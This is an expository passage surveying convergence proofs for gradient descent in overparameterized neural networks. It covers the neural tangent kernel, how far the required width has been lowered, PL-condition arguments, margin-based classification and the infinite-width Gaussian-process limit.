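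In another of their experiments, a network with 150 hidden layers of 10 neurons failed to fit 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). With 1,000 of its neurons connected to the output, it reached zero training error within 200 epochs. This agrees with the theorem, but the new connections also give the early layers a much shorter route to the output, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the absence of spurious valleys.

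The argument gives no bound on training time either. Independent columns can be almost dependent, which makes regression slow. In the two-point example with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, the loss curves about 119 times as strongly in one direction of the output weights as in the other. With u₂ = 1.01 the ratio is about 160,000, and gradient descent on the output weights needs on the order of that many steps. The output weights that fit the data also grow, from −1 and 1 to about −199 and 198. In their sigmoid-network experiments, Nguyen and colleagues allowed 5,000 epochs for training the output weights alone and 1,000 for training the whole network, because training the output weights alone often converged much more slowly.

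Finally, ordinary gradient descent changes all the layers at once, so H changes at every step. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, applies the zero-volume argument to this case for a broad family of analytic networks, including some transformers. Under further conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point gets close to a critical point. Wang also proves that every critical point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum.

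Together these results do not guarantee a perfect fit, because training can approach the exceptional set. In the three-point example, all the spurious minima have identical input weights, so they lie in a set of zero volume, yet gradient flow reaches them from a set of starting points with positive volume. A proof that gradient descent fits the data must also control how the features move during training and show that they do not become nearly dependent.

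## Why gradient descent provably succeeds in extremely wide networks

Early convergence proofs make the network so wide that its features hardly change during training, which keeps them from becoming nearly dependent. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave a short proof of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their network is

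f(x) = (1/√m) Σ s_r σ(w_r · x), summed over r = 1, …, m.

The output weights s_r are random signs, +1 or −1, and stay fixed. Training changes only the hidden weight vectors w_r, whose entries start as independent standard Gaussians. This is the reverse of the last-layer setup, where training changes only the output weights, and it makes the problem non-convex. The inputs have length 1, the labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, and the neurons have no bias terms. The loss is L = ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of errors on the n training points and the ½ avoids some factors of 2.

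### The neural tangent kernel

For two inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters:

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small gradient step that raises the network's prediction on x changes its prediction on x′. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 in a study of infinitely wide networks. Its values on the n training points form an n × n matrix K with entries K(x_i, x_j). This matrix equals JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the n predictions with respect to the parameters, so it has no negative eigenvalues and is invertible exactly when J has rank n.

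This matrix controls how the errors shrink. Gradient flow moves the parameters by dθ/dt = −∇L = −Jᵀr. By the chain rule, the errors then change by

dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr.

The equation is exact for any differentiable network of any width, although K itself may change during training. It follows that

d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀKr ≤ −2λ_min(K)‖r‖²,

where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If this eigenvalue never falls below λ₀/2 for some positive number λ₀, then

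‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t)‖r(0)‖²,

and the loss decays exponentially to zero. So it is enough to keep K away from singular matrices.

In the ReLU network, the gradient with respect to w_r is s_r x/√m if neuron r is active on x, and zero otherwise. Therefore

K_ij = (x_i · x_j) × (the fraction of neurons active on both x_i and x_j).

K changes only when a neuron switches on or off at a training point. At the start of training in a very wide network, the fraction of neurons active on two given training points is close to the probability that a random neuron is active on both. This probability is (π − φ)/(2π), where φ is the angle between the points. The limiting matrix K^∞ thus has entries cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π), which depend only on the inputs. Du and colleagues prove that its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

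For two inputs at an angle φ, the eigenvalues are ½ ± cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π). The smaller one is ½ at 90 degrees, ⅓ at 60 degrees and about 0.0029 at 1 degree. It must be zero at 0 degrees, where the inputs coincide, because no network can fit two different labels to the same input.

### Closing the loop

The errors decay if K stays well away from singular, K stays close to its starting value if the neurons move little, and the neurons move little if the errors decay quickly. The proof turns this apparent circle into a valid argument:

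1. **At the start, K is close to K^∞.** Each entry of K is an average over m independent neurons. If m is at least of order n²/λ₀², up to a logarithm, then λ_min(K) is at least ¾λ₀ at the start with high probability.
2. **Small movements are harmless.** Suppose no neuron has moved farther than R. Then neuron r can have switched at x_i only if w_r · x_i started between −R and R. This number starts as a standard Gaussian, so the probability is at most about 0.8R. On average, each entry of K has changed by at most 1.6R, and all n² entries together by at most 1.6n²R. The smallest eigenvalue cannot have changed by more than this total. So if R is a small enough multiple of λ₀/n², λ_min(K) is still at least λ₀/2, with high probability.
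3. **Decaying errors mean small movements.** The speed of a neuron is at most (1/√m) Σ |r_i|, which is at most √(n/m)‖r‖. While λ_min(K) is at least λ₀/2, the norm ‖r‖ decays at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Adding up the motion over all time gives a distance of at most 2√n‖r(0)‖/(√m λ₀).
4. **A wide enough network never leaves the safe region.** Choose m so large that the distance in step 3 is less than R. If some neuron ever moved as far as R, there would be a first time at which this happened. Until then, step 2 guarantees that λ_min(K) is at least λ₀/2, so step 3 puts every neuron closer to its start than R. This is a contradiction.

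The distance in step 3 shrinks like 1/√m. A wide network can still change its predictions by a fixed amount because the small contributions of its m neurons add up. The parameters move so little that the network behaves like its linearization at initialization, which theorists call lazy training.

Training the output weights as well adds another matrix with no negative eigenvalues to K. This cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, but the proof must now also bound how far the output weights move. Du and colleagues show that this increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

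### Where the powers of n come from

Steps 2 and 3 together require √m to exceed a constant times n³/λ₀². The factors have these origins:

| Origin | Factor in √m |
|---|---|
| All n errors may push a neuron the same way | √n |
| The norm of the initial errors, ‖r(0)‖ | √n |
| All n² entries of K may change | n² |
| The errors take a time of order 1/λ₀ to decay | 1/λ₀ |
| The smallest eigenvalue may fall by only a fraction of λ₀ | 1/λ₀ |
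| Product | n³/λ₀² |

The vector of initial errors has norm of order √n because the labels are bounded and each initial prediction has variance ½. Squaring the product gives the width the theorem requires, m of order n⁶/λ₀⁴.

For n = 1,000, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. Every diagonal entry of K^∞ is ½, so its eigenvalues average ½ and λ₀ cannot exceed ½. The formula therefore requires at least 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons, ignoring its constant. The width also grows with the inverse cube of the allowed failure probability, so a limit of 10 percent multiplies this number by 1,000.

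The proof extends to real gradient descent, which takes steps of positive size, if the step size η is of order λ₀/n². Each step then multiplies the bound on the loss by 1 − ηλ₀/2, so reducing the bound by a constant factor takes on the order of n²/λ₀² steps. For n = 1,000, that is at least four million steps, again ignoring constants.

Du and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random unit vectors with 1,000 entries each and random Gaussian labels, for 100 passes through the data. Wider networks trained faster, a smaller share of their activations switched, and the neuron that moved farthest moved less. These trends match the proof at widths a computer can handle. The theorem requires an enormous width because its proof allows for the worst case at each step, for example that the changes in all n² entries of K add up.

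### The first proofs for deep networks

Within about a month, three groups had proofs for deep networks. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, write the kernel matrix as a sum of one matrix per layer. None of these has a negative eigenvalue, so the proof only needs to keep one of them away from singular. They also assume a smooth activation, which lowers the power of n in the required width. With one hidden layer, moving each neuron by at most R changes every entry of K by at most a constant times R, so the whole matrix changes by order nR instead of n²R. The required width then falls from n⁶/λ₀⁴ to n⁴/λ₀⁴.

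For deeper fully connected networks, this width also grows exponentially with depth, but for residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input, it grows only with the square of the depth. Du and colleagues considered this a theoretical advantage of residual networks.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, disagreed. Their proof covers the ReLU and requires a width polynomial in the depth for both kinds of network. They objected that the rival theorem depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a complicated kernel matrix. The rival proof shows that this eigenvalue is positive, but not how small it can be. Their theorem depends instead on δ, the smallest distance between two inputs.

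| Proof | Network | Width, up to constants and logarithms | Steps to reach loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | (n²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) |
| Du and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation | 2^(O(ℓ)) n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 2^(O(ℓ)) (n²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n²⁴ℓ¹²/δ⁸ | (n⁶ℓ²/δ²) log(1/ε) |

In the second row, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the deep network's kernel matrix, and 2^(O(ℓ)) means exponential growth in the depth ℓ. The figures come from a comparison in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019).

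With 1,000 training points, n²⁴ is 10⁷², which is not an estimate of the width that training needs. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the powers, and that most come from a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's corner at zero. Zou and Gu soon reduced n²⁴ to n⁸, and later proofs reduced the required width much further. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) includes a proof for widths linear in n.

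The third early proof, in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018), covers binary classification with a broad family of losses. Like the first two, it shows that the weights stay in a small region around their starting values.

The assumption that K hardly varies can also fail in deep networks. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, cite a 2019 result that the random fluctuations of the kernel grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. For the assumption to hold, a network therefore has to be much wider than it is deep, whatever the size of its training set.

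### What the theorem assumes

Real datasets almost always meet the assumption that no two inputs are parallel, but λ₀ can still be tiny, and the required width depends on it. The smallest eigenvalue of K^∞ is no larger than that of the 2 × 2 block for any pair of inputs, so a single pair 1 degree apart puts λ₀ below 0.0029, however well separated the other points are. This multiplies the required width by more than 900 million compared with λ₀ = ½.

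λ₀ also hides a dependence on n. If the input dimension stays fixed as n grows, the unit vectors crowd together, the smallest angle tends to zero, and λ₀ does too. The width then grows faster than n⁶. Zou and Gu prove that λ₀ is at least a constant times δ/n², under the extra assumption that all inputs share one positive coordinate, which acts as a constant term. Substituting this bound turns n⁶/λ₀⁴ into n¹⁴/δ⁴, or 10⁴²/δ⁴ for 1,000 points.

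That is also a worst case. For 1,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, like those in Du and colleagues' experiment, the formula for K^∞ gives a λ₀ of roughly ¼, because such vectors are nearly perpendicular. λ₀ tends to be much smaller for real data because similar inputs, such as photographs of similar objects, are far from perpendicular.

The squared loss matters because its gradient with respect to the predictions is the error vector r, which makes the equation dr/dt = −Kr linear once K is nearly constant. Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend their result to other smooth losses, and for classification they prove that training reaches 100 percent accuracy on the training set.

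Assuming a small learning rate excludes some common behaviour. Marreddy and Liu (2026) point out in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* that large learning rates often produce nonlinear, transient effects that the kernel theory cannot predict.

The proof depends on the factor 1/√m in front of the network. If we replace it with 1/m, the kernel becomes m times smaller and training m times slower. Each neuron also moves √m times more slowly at any given error, but for m times as long. The bound on its total movement becomes 2√n‖r(0)‖/λ₀, which no longer contains m, so widening the network can't make this bound small enough to complete the proof. The laziness thus comes from how the output scales with width, and other scalings allow the features to change.

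### Large gradients instead of convexity

The proof does not show that the loss is convex near the starting point. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that convexity is the wrong property to look for, because an overparameterized loss is typically not convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of a perfect fit. One example is the toy network with output vw and label 1, whose perfect fits form a curve.

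Their alternative is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. The loss satisfies it on a region, with constant μ > 0, if

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

everywhere in that region. The gradient must be large wherever the loss is large, so the region contains no critical points except perfect fits. The original condition compares the gradient with the gap between L and its minimum value. *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests that it found little use because one cannot check it at a point without knowing that minimum. When a perfect fit has zero loss, this difficulty disappears.

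For the squared loss, the kernel matrix gives the constant directly. Since ∇L = Jᵀr,

½‖∇L‖² = ½rᵀKr ≥ ½λ_min(K)‖r‖² = λ_min(K)L.

The condition therefore holds with μ equal to the smallest value of λ_min(K) in the region. For the toy network, K is the single number v² + w², so the condition holds outside any disc centered at the origin, with μ equal to the square of the disc's radius. It fails for every μ only at the saddle at the origin.

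The condition also limits how far training can travel. Along gradient flow,

d‖r‖/dt = −‖∇L‖²/‖r‖ ≤ −√μ‖∇L‖.

The right-hand side is −√μ times the speed of the parameters, so the path has length at most ‖r(0)‖/√μ. If the condition holds in a ball of that radius around the start, gradient flow never leaves the ball and converges to a perfect fit inside it. Liu and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for gradient descent, with a larger ball. The theorem also proves that a perfect fit exists, without a separate memorization construction.

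To apply this to networks with twice-differentiable activations, they use the fact that the second derivatives of the output shrink like 1/√m within any fixed distance of a random start, so K changes little in the ball. The width they require is of order nR^(6ℓ−4)/(λ₀ − μ)², up to logarithmic factors, where R is the radius of the ball and grows at least like √n. With one hidden layer (ℓ = 2), the exponent of R is 8, so the width is at least of order n⁵.

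The PL view also shows that a constant kernel is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Suppose we pass the output of a wide network through a nonlinear function whose slope is always at least ρ > 0. The kernel can now change substantially during training, but its smallest eigenvalue is at least ρ² times that of the original network. The PL condition therefore still holds, and gradient descent still converges exponentially. The argument depends on K staying away from singular matrices, which is possible in principle even while the features change.

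In networks narrow enough that p < n, K is singular everywhere, because its rank is at most p. When p > n, Liu and colleagues expect the singular points to form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. They also consider an idealized case in which the entries of J are independent Gaussians. For n = 10,000 and p = 20,301, as in the running example at width 100, their formula bounds the typical ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K by about 580. With p = 10,001, the bound is about 3.7 billion. So in this idealized case, twice as many parameters as data points is enough for K to be typically well conditioned.

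The Jacobians of actual networks have more structure, and the dimension count can be far off. In the running example at width 1,000, the predicted singular set is 1,093,002 dimensions short of the full space. But with a smooth activation that is zero at zero, K has rank one everywhere on Cooper's star locus, which is only 103,001 dimensions short. The star locus still has zero volume, so a random start avoids it. However, the dimension count gives no lower bound on μ along the training path, whereas the kernel argument does for extremely wide networks.

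Liu and colleagues also consider networks too small to fit the training data perfectly. They require the PL condition only while the loss is above some level ε, and show that gradient descent then brings the loss below ε exponentially fast. They conjecture that many large models behave as if they were overparameterized until early stopping ends training.

### Why the standard rate is too pessimistic

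Even if networks were wide enough for the theorem to apply, its rate would poorly predict how fast they train. Marreddy and Liu trained a network with five convolutional layers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Over 200 steps, the standard bound on the loss barely fell because λ_min(K) was so small, while the actual loss fell quickly.

The reason is that different parts of the error shrink at different rates. When K is constant, its eigenvectors u_i, with eigenvalues λ_i, give the loss after t steps:

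L = ½ Σ (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) (u_i · r(0))².

The standard bound replaces every λ_i with the smallest eigenvalue, as if the whole error lay in the slowest direction.

For the two inputs 1 degree apart, the eigenvalues are about 0.997 for the direction in which both predictions change together and 0.0029 for the direction in which they change by opposite amounts. If the labels are 1 and 1.02 and both predictions start at zero, only about 0.01 percent of the loss lies in the second, slower direction, and the rest disappears about 350 times as fast. If the labels are 1 and −1, the whole loss lies in the slower direction and the standard rate is right.

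Marreddy and Liu find the same pattern in real data. Except for the few largest eigenvalues, the squared component of the label vector along u_i is roughly proportional to λ_i², and the squared component of the initial error vector is roughly proportional to λ_i. They measured this in a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and in the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of Tiny ImageNet. They used batches of 100 images, because the smallest eigenvalues of larger matrices are hard to compute accurately, and averaged each measurement over 500 batches. The alignment persisted throughout training.

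If the initial error follows this pattern exactly, with proportionality constant c, the formula for the loss becomes

L ≈ (c/2) Σ λ_i(1 − ηλ_i)^(2t).

This curve closely tracked the actual loss in their experiments. It also gives a bound on training time that removes most of the dependence on n. For example, if λ_i falls like 1/i², the standard bound guarantees loss ε after on the order of n² log(1/ε) steps at a fixed learning rate, while the new one guarantees it after at most on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) steps, however large n is.

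Only part of the measured alignment has been proved. Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels, Marreddy and Liu prove that a close pair of inputs produces at least one small eigenvalue with a small label component. They do not prove the pattern for the whole spectrum, and their convergence theorem assumes that the initial error is aligned.

This explanation does not cover the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because random labels break the assumption that similar inputs tend to have similar labels. If a fixed kernel described training, random labels should put much more of the error into the slow directions and make training far slower. In the experiment, training took longer by only a small constant factor, which suggests that a fixed kernel does not fully describe how those networks trained.

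The new theorem also does not solve the width problem. Its width condition still contains λ_min, raised to the power −10 for a network with one hidden layer, compared with −4 in Du and colleagues' original theorem. The networks in the experiments were far narrower than the theorem requires, so it does not explain the close match observed between the predicted and actual curves.

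## How far the width requirement has been lowered

Cooper's three regimes reflect what theorists could prove by 2020, when most proofs that gradient descent reaches a perfect fit applied to extremely wide networks. By 2022 there was a proof for mildly overparameterized networks with about n parameters, although it applies only when training is lazy. So the boundaries between the regimes do not separate networks that gradient descent can train from those it cannot.

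### From n⁶ to n² neurons

For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, Du and colleagues needed a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix K^∞. Two changes to their proof reduce this to n²/λ₀².

The original proof adds up the changes in all n² entries of K. But if neurons move by at most R, then with high probability no single entry changes by more than about 2R, and the smallest eigenvalue changes by at most the root of the sum of squares, 2nR. This replaces a factor of n² in √m with n, which gives a width of n⁴/λ₀⁴. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, credit this bound to a 2019 paper by Zhao Song and Xin Yang. (The title of that paper refers to a quadratic bound, but it holds only under extra conditions, including nearly perpendicular inputs.)

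The other change, by Munteanu and colleagues, concerns the factor 1/√m in front of the network, which keeps the initial predictions from growing with the width. They create the neurons in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output signs. The initial predictions are then exactly zero, so the factor can go. Without it, the errors decay m times as fast, while each neuron moves only √m times as fast at a given error. The total distance becomes

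2√n‖r(0)‖/(mλ₀),

which shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. Since ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n and R may be of order λ₀/n, a width of order n²/λ₀² is enough.

For n = 1,000 and the largest possible λ₀, ½, this is 4 million neurons instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁹, ignoring constants. Comparing K with K^∞ at the start of training already takes about n²/λ₀² neurons, so controlling the training no longer raises the power of n. The bound holds for worst-case inputs, but it can grow faster than n² because λ₀ can depend on n. If λ₀ is as small as δ/n², where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs, the width is n⁶/δ².

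With one hidden layer and worst-case inputs, no proof can lower the required width below order n. The reason is again a set of inputs with alternating labels, which Munteanu and colleagues place evenly around a circle instead of along a line.

For deep networks, Zou and Gu lowered the required width from n²⁴ to n⁸ by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a shorter training path. For stochastic gradient descent with a fixed batch size, their proof requires a width of n¹⁷.

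### One layer of n neurons

K is a sum of one matrix per layer. The output layer's matrix is HᵀH, where the columns of H are the last hidden layer's outputs on the n training points. Adding the other layers' matrices cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so K is invertible whenever the columns of H are linearly independent, the same condition that produces the descending straight lines in very wide networks. A convergence proof then only has to show that H changes little. For a ReLU network, this is easier than tracking all of K, because a small change in the weights changes a neuron's output only slightly but can switch its derivative from 0 to 1.

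Quynh Nguyen's 2021 proof for deep ReLU networks uses this idea. It covers standard gradient descent on all layers and needs only one wide layer, whose width is linear, quadratic or cubic in n depending on the initialization. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer Followed by Pyramidal Topology* (2020), by Nguyen and Marco Mondelli, puts the wide layer directly after the input. The later layers can have constant widths as long as none is wider than the layer before it. The wide layer needs n neurons with a suitable initialization and on the order of n² with a common random one.

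When the input dimension and the other widths stay fixed, a network with one layer of n neurons has on the order of n parameters, though the constant is large. For example, a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 10,000 and 10 neurons has 1,110,021 parameters, or about 111 for each of 10,000 training points.

*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) covers training both layers of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. Its proof needs about n^1.5 parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the training inputs are well spread out. With input dimension a, that means n^1.5/a neurons, or about n neurons in the running example, where a is √n.

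This exponent is not directly comparable with the others because the theorem assumes that the vector of all n labels has Euclidean norm at most 1, whereas labels of constant size give a vector with norm of order √n. The theorem also assumes that the output weights stay bounded during training.

Song and colleagues wanted to leave room for features to change, so their theorem fixes the product of the two layers' initial scales but not the ratio. They show that training must become lazy if the output weights start much smaller than the hidden weights. Starting them much larger might avoid this, but they don't prove that it does. In their experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a network already trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits). Training error reached zero at every ratio, while test error fell as the output weights' initial scale grew.

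### About n parameters

The pairing trick has a further consequence. Once the initial predictions are zero, we can multiply the network's output by any constant α without changing the initial error. The kernel matrix becomes α²K, and the earlier bound on the length of the training path becomes

‖y‖/(α√μ),

where μ is the smallest value of λ_min(K) along the path. The path shrinks as α grows, but the distance the parameters can move before K becomes singular does not depend on α. So for a smooth activation, if K is invertible at the start, a large enough α guarantees that gradient flow reaches a perfect fit. The argument contains no condition on the width.

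Even the toy network with two weights can be lazy. Let its output be αvw and the label be 1, and start at v = 0 and w = 1. With α = 1, gradient flow ends near v = 0.79 and w = 1.27, and K = v² + w² more than doubles. With α = 100, it ends near v = 0.01 and w = 1.00005, and K rises by only 0.02 percent.

The remaining step is to prove, for a network with only about n parameters, a positive lower bound on λ_min(K) at a random start, which makes K invertible. Simone Bombari, Mohammad Hossein Amani and Marco Mondelli did this in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) for deep networks with about n parameters and about √n neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

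This is possible because the weights between two hidden layers are more numerous than the neurons. Let h_i be the outputs of the second-to-last hidden layer on training point i, and let g_i be the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the inputs of the last hidden layer's neurons. The derivative with respect to the weight from neuron k to neuron j is the j-th entry of g_i times the k-th entry of h_i. These weights therefore contribute a matrix with entries

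(g_i · g_j)(h_i · h_j)

to K. The numbers g_i · g_j form a matrix of rank at most m, and so do the numbers h_i · h_j, so both matrices are singular when m is below n. But their entrywise product can have rank m². For example, suppose m = 2 and four training points produce the four possible pairs of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each matrix has rank 2, yet the entrywise product is the 4 × 4 identity matrix. In the running example at width 100, the rank can reach 10,000, exactly the number of training points.

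The proof that the rank is full relies on random data. For fixed weights, independently drawn inputs give independent gradients, one per training point. These gradients are the rows of the matrix, so random matrix theory can bound its smallest singular value from below if it has enough columns. The inputs must come from a distribution under which smooth functions of the input concentrate near their averages, so the theorem doesn't cover every set of distinct points. The activation must be nonlinear with a bounded, smoothly varying slope, which excludes the ReLU. No hidden layer may be much wider than the one before it, and the product of the last two hidden widths must exceed n by a factor of some power of log n.

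Bombari and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges from a special initialization, which makes the network's initial predictions zero and keeps training lazy. This extends the guarantee for extremely wide networks to mildly overparameterized ones. It also shows that training can be lazy because of the initialization, not only because of width.

Andrea Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong had proved a related result for one hidden layer in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020). For inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, with n and a growing at polynomially related rates, λ_min(K) stays bounded away from zero once am exceeds n by a factor of a power of log n. In the running example, that is about 100 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The circle of alternating labels needs order n neurons, so this result also depends on random inputs in many dimensions.

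The table lists results for the squared loss, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Network and activation | Layers trained | Data | Size required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | Hidden layers | Inputs at least δ apart | Width n⁸ℓ¹²/δ⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, smooth | Hidden layer | Well-spread inputs | n² parameters |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | Deep, smoothed leaky ReLU | All | Generic inputs | One layer of n or n² neurons |
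| Nguyen (2021) | Deep, ReLU | All | Depends on initialization | One layer of n, n² or n³ neurons |
| Song and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth | Both | Well-spread inputs, small labels | n^1.5 parameters |
| Munteanu and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Hidden layer | No parallel inputs | Width n²/λ₀² |
| Montanari and Zhong | One hidden layer, linearized | Hidden layer | Random inputs on a sphere | n parameters |
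| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth | All | Random inputs | n parameters, √n neurons |

### Classification with a margin

For an easier problem, some theorems require a width that grows only like a power of log n. In this problem, the labels are +1 or −1 and are related to the inputs in a way that the initial network can already detect.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, measure this with a margin γ. Suppose a rule assigns to each possible starting weight vector w a direction v(w) of length at most 1. A neuron with output sign s moves along s·v(w). The rule has margin γ if, for every training point,

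y_i E[v(w) · x_i, counted only when w · x_i > 0] ≥ γ,

where the average runs over random w. In words, moving every neuron by the rule pushes every prediction towards its correct side.

In a network with m neurons, the push on one training point is an average of m independent numbers between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, the push falls below γ/2 with probability at most e^(−mγ²/8). The chance that this happens for at least one of the n points is at most n times that bound, so it is at most 10 percent once m is at least (8/γ²) ln(10n). For γ = 0.1, that is about 9,200 neurons for 10,000 points and 16,600 for 100 million. With 100 inputs, the 16,600-neuron network has about one hidden weight for every 60 training points.

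This calculation covers only the start of training. To control the rest, Ji and Telgarsky need a width of order γ⁻⁸, times logarithmic factors. Munteanu and colleagues reduce this to γ⁻² log n with paired neurons. Both results use the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. A misclassified point has a loss of at least ln 2, so if the average loss is below (ln 2)/n, every point is classified correctly. Reaching such a low loss adds only logarithmic factors to the width.

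Fitting arbitrary labels requires an invertible kernel matrix, so that training can correct every possible list of errors. A margin requires only one direction that separates the training points under their given labels, and a network with fewer parameters than training points can have one. This advantage disappears when the labels are random. Ji and Telgarsky prove that γ is then at most 1/√(20n) with probability 90 percent, so even γ⁻² is at least 20n. These theorems therefore do not explain how the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels.

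A width requirement that grows only logarithmically can also start from a large value. In one of Ji and Telgarsky's examples, the label depends on two of the *a* input coordinates and the rest are noise. They prove that γ is at least 1/(60*a*), and there are 2^*a* possible inputs. For *a* = 20, the bound guarantees only that γ⁻² is at most 1.44 million, which is more than the 1.05 million possible inputs.

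Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) extended the result to deep networks in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* Earlier proofs required the error of the linear approximation to be as small as the target loss. Their proof requires only that this error stay below a constant such as 1/8, and it still holds if a few points have no margin. If they assume only that inputs with different labels are some distance apart, which allows random labels, the required width returns to order n¹²ℓ²².

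The dependence on depth has also improved. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) requires a width of order ℓ¹⁶/γ⁸. For ten layers, the factor ℓ¹⁶ is still 10¹⁶. As in the earlier proofs, the weights stay near their starting values.

### Convergence without lazy training

Wang's 2026 theorem for general analytic architectures requires one feedforward block near the output to have more than nb hidden neurons, where b is the number of outputs. The other layers can be narrow, and the weights do not have to stay near their starting values.

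The theorem needs K to be invertible at every step, which a zero-volume argument provides for almost every start after a tiny rescaling of the layers. (It also excludes finitely many learning rates.) If μ_t is the smallest eigenvalue of K at step t, and L is now half the average squared error, then

‖∇L‖² ≥ (2μ_t/n)L.

The loss therefore falls at every step until the gradient is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. At that point the inequality guarantees only that L is at most nε²/(2μ_t). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.005/μ_t, which is 5,000 if μ_t has fallen to a millionth, too large to be useful. Wang proves that μ_t is positive but gives no lower bound that holds throughout training, so the theorem establishes convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, not to a global minimum.

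Permitted learning rates are also larger than in lazy-training proofs. Wang shows that, under a standard initialization and further scaling assumptions, these rates depend on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, not on the largest width.

Zheng and colleagues change the training method to get close to a global minimum at a fixed finite width. Each step minimizes the loss plus a penalty on how far the network's function moves. The steps use a Gauss–Newton-type method, which corrects the gradient for how parameter changes affect the function. They assume that each step has a best solution near the current weights, that the network can closely approximate the ideal step, and that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions.

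The theorem also requires all p parameters to have independent effects on the function. This is impossible on n training points when p exceeds n, because the predictions can change in only n independent directions. The result therefore applies to approximating a function over a whole domain of inputs, not to interpolating a small training set with an overparameterized network.

### Ordinary training at width √n

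None of these theorems shows that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly when a network has an ordinary activation and about n parameters, all its layers train from a standard random start, and its features change. Bombari and colleagues' result covers networks with about n parameters but relies on lazy training. Wang's result allows features to change but requires a layer wider than n and does not guarantee a perfect fit.

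A rough estimate suggests why the combination is hard. In the running example at width 100, with neuron outputs of order 1 and initial weights scaled so that signals keep their size from layer to layer, the squared gradient of each prediction is of order 100. The label vector has length about 100, so the linearized network must move its weights a distance of order 100/√100 = 10 to fit random labels. The 100 × 100 matrix between the hidden layers starts with length about 10. The weights must therefore move about as far as their initial size, so a proof cannot treat K as nearly constant and would have to show that K stays away from singular matrices while the features change.

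## The infinite-width limit with a fixed kernel

Training can change the kernel matrix K a great deal in a network of width √n, but as m goes to infinity with n fixed, K stops changing during training. The convergence proofs for extremely wide networks used a weaker version of this fact to show that training fits the data. In the limit, the trained network's prediction on any new input also has an exact formula, that of kernel regression, so theorists can study the result of training without running it. Simon and colleagues count kernel regression among the solvable settings of deep learning theory, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator in physics.

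### Random wide networks are Gaussian processes

The output of an untrained network with one hidden layer is a sum of m terms, each a neuron's output times its output weight. If the output weights are drawn independently, with mean zero and variance g/m for some constant g, the terms are independent and each has variance of order 1/m. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as m grows. The same argument works for several inputs at once, so the outputs on any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean (zero here) and the covariance of its values at each pair of inputs determine its distribution.

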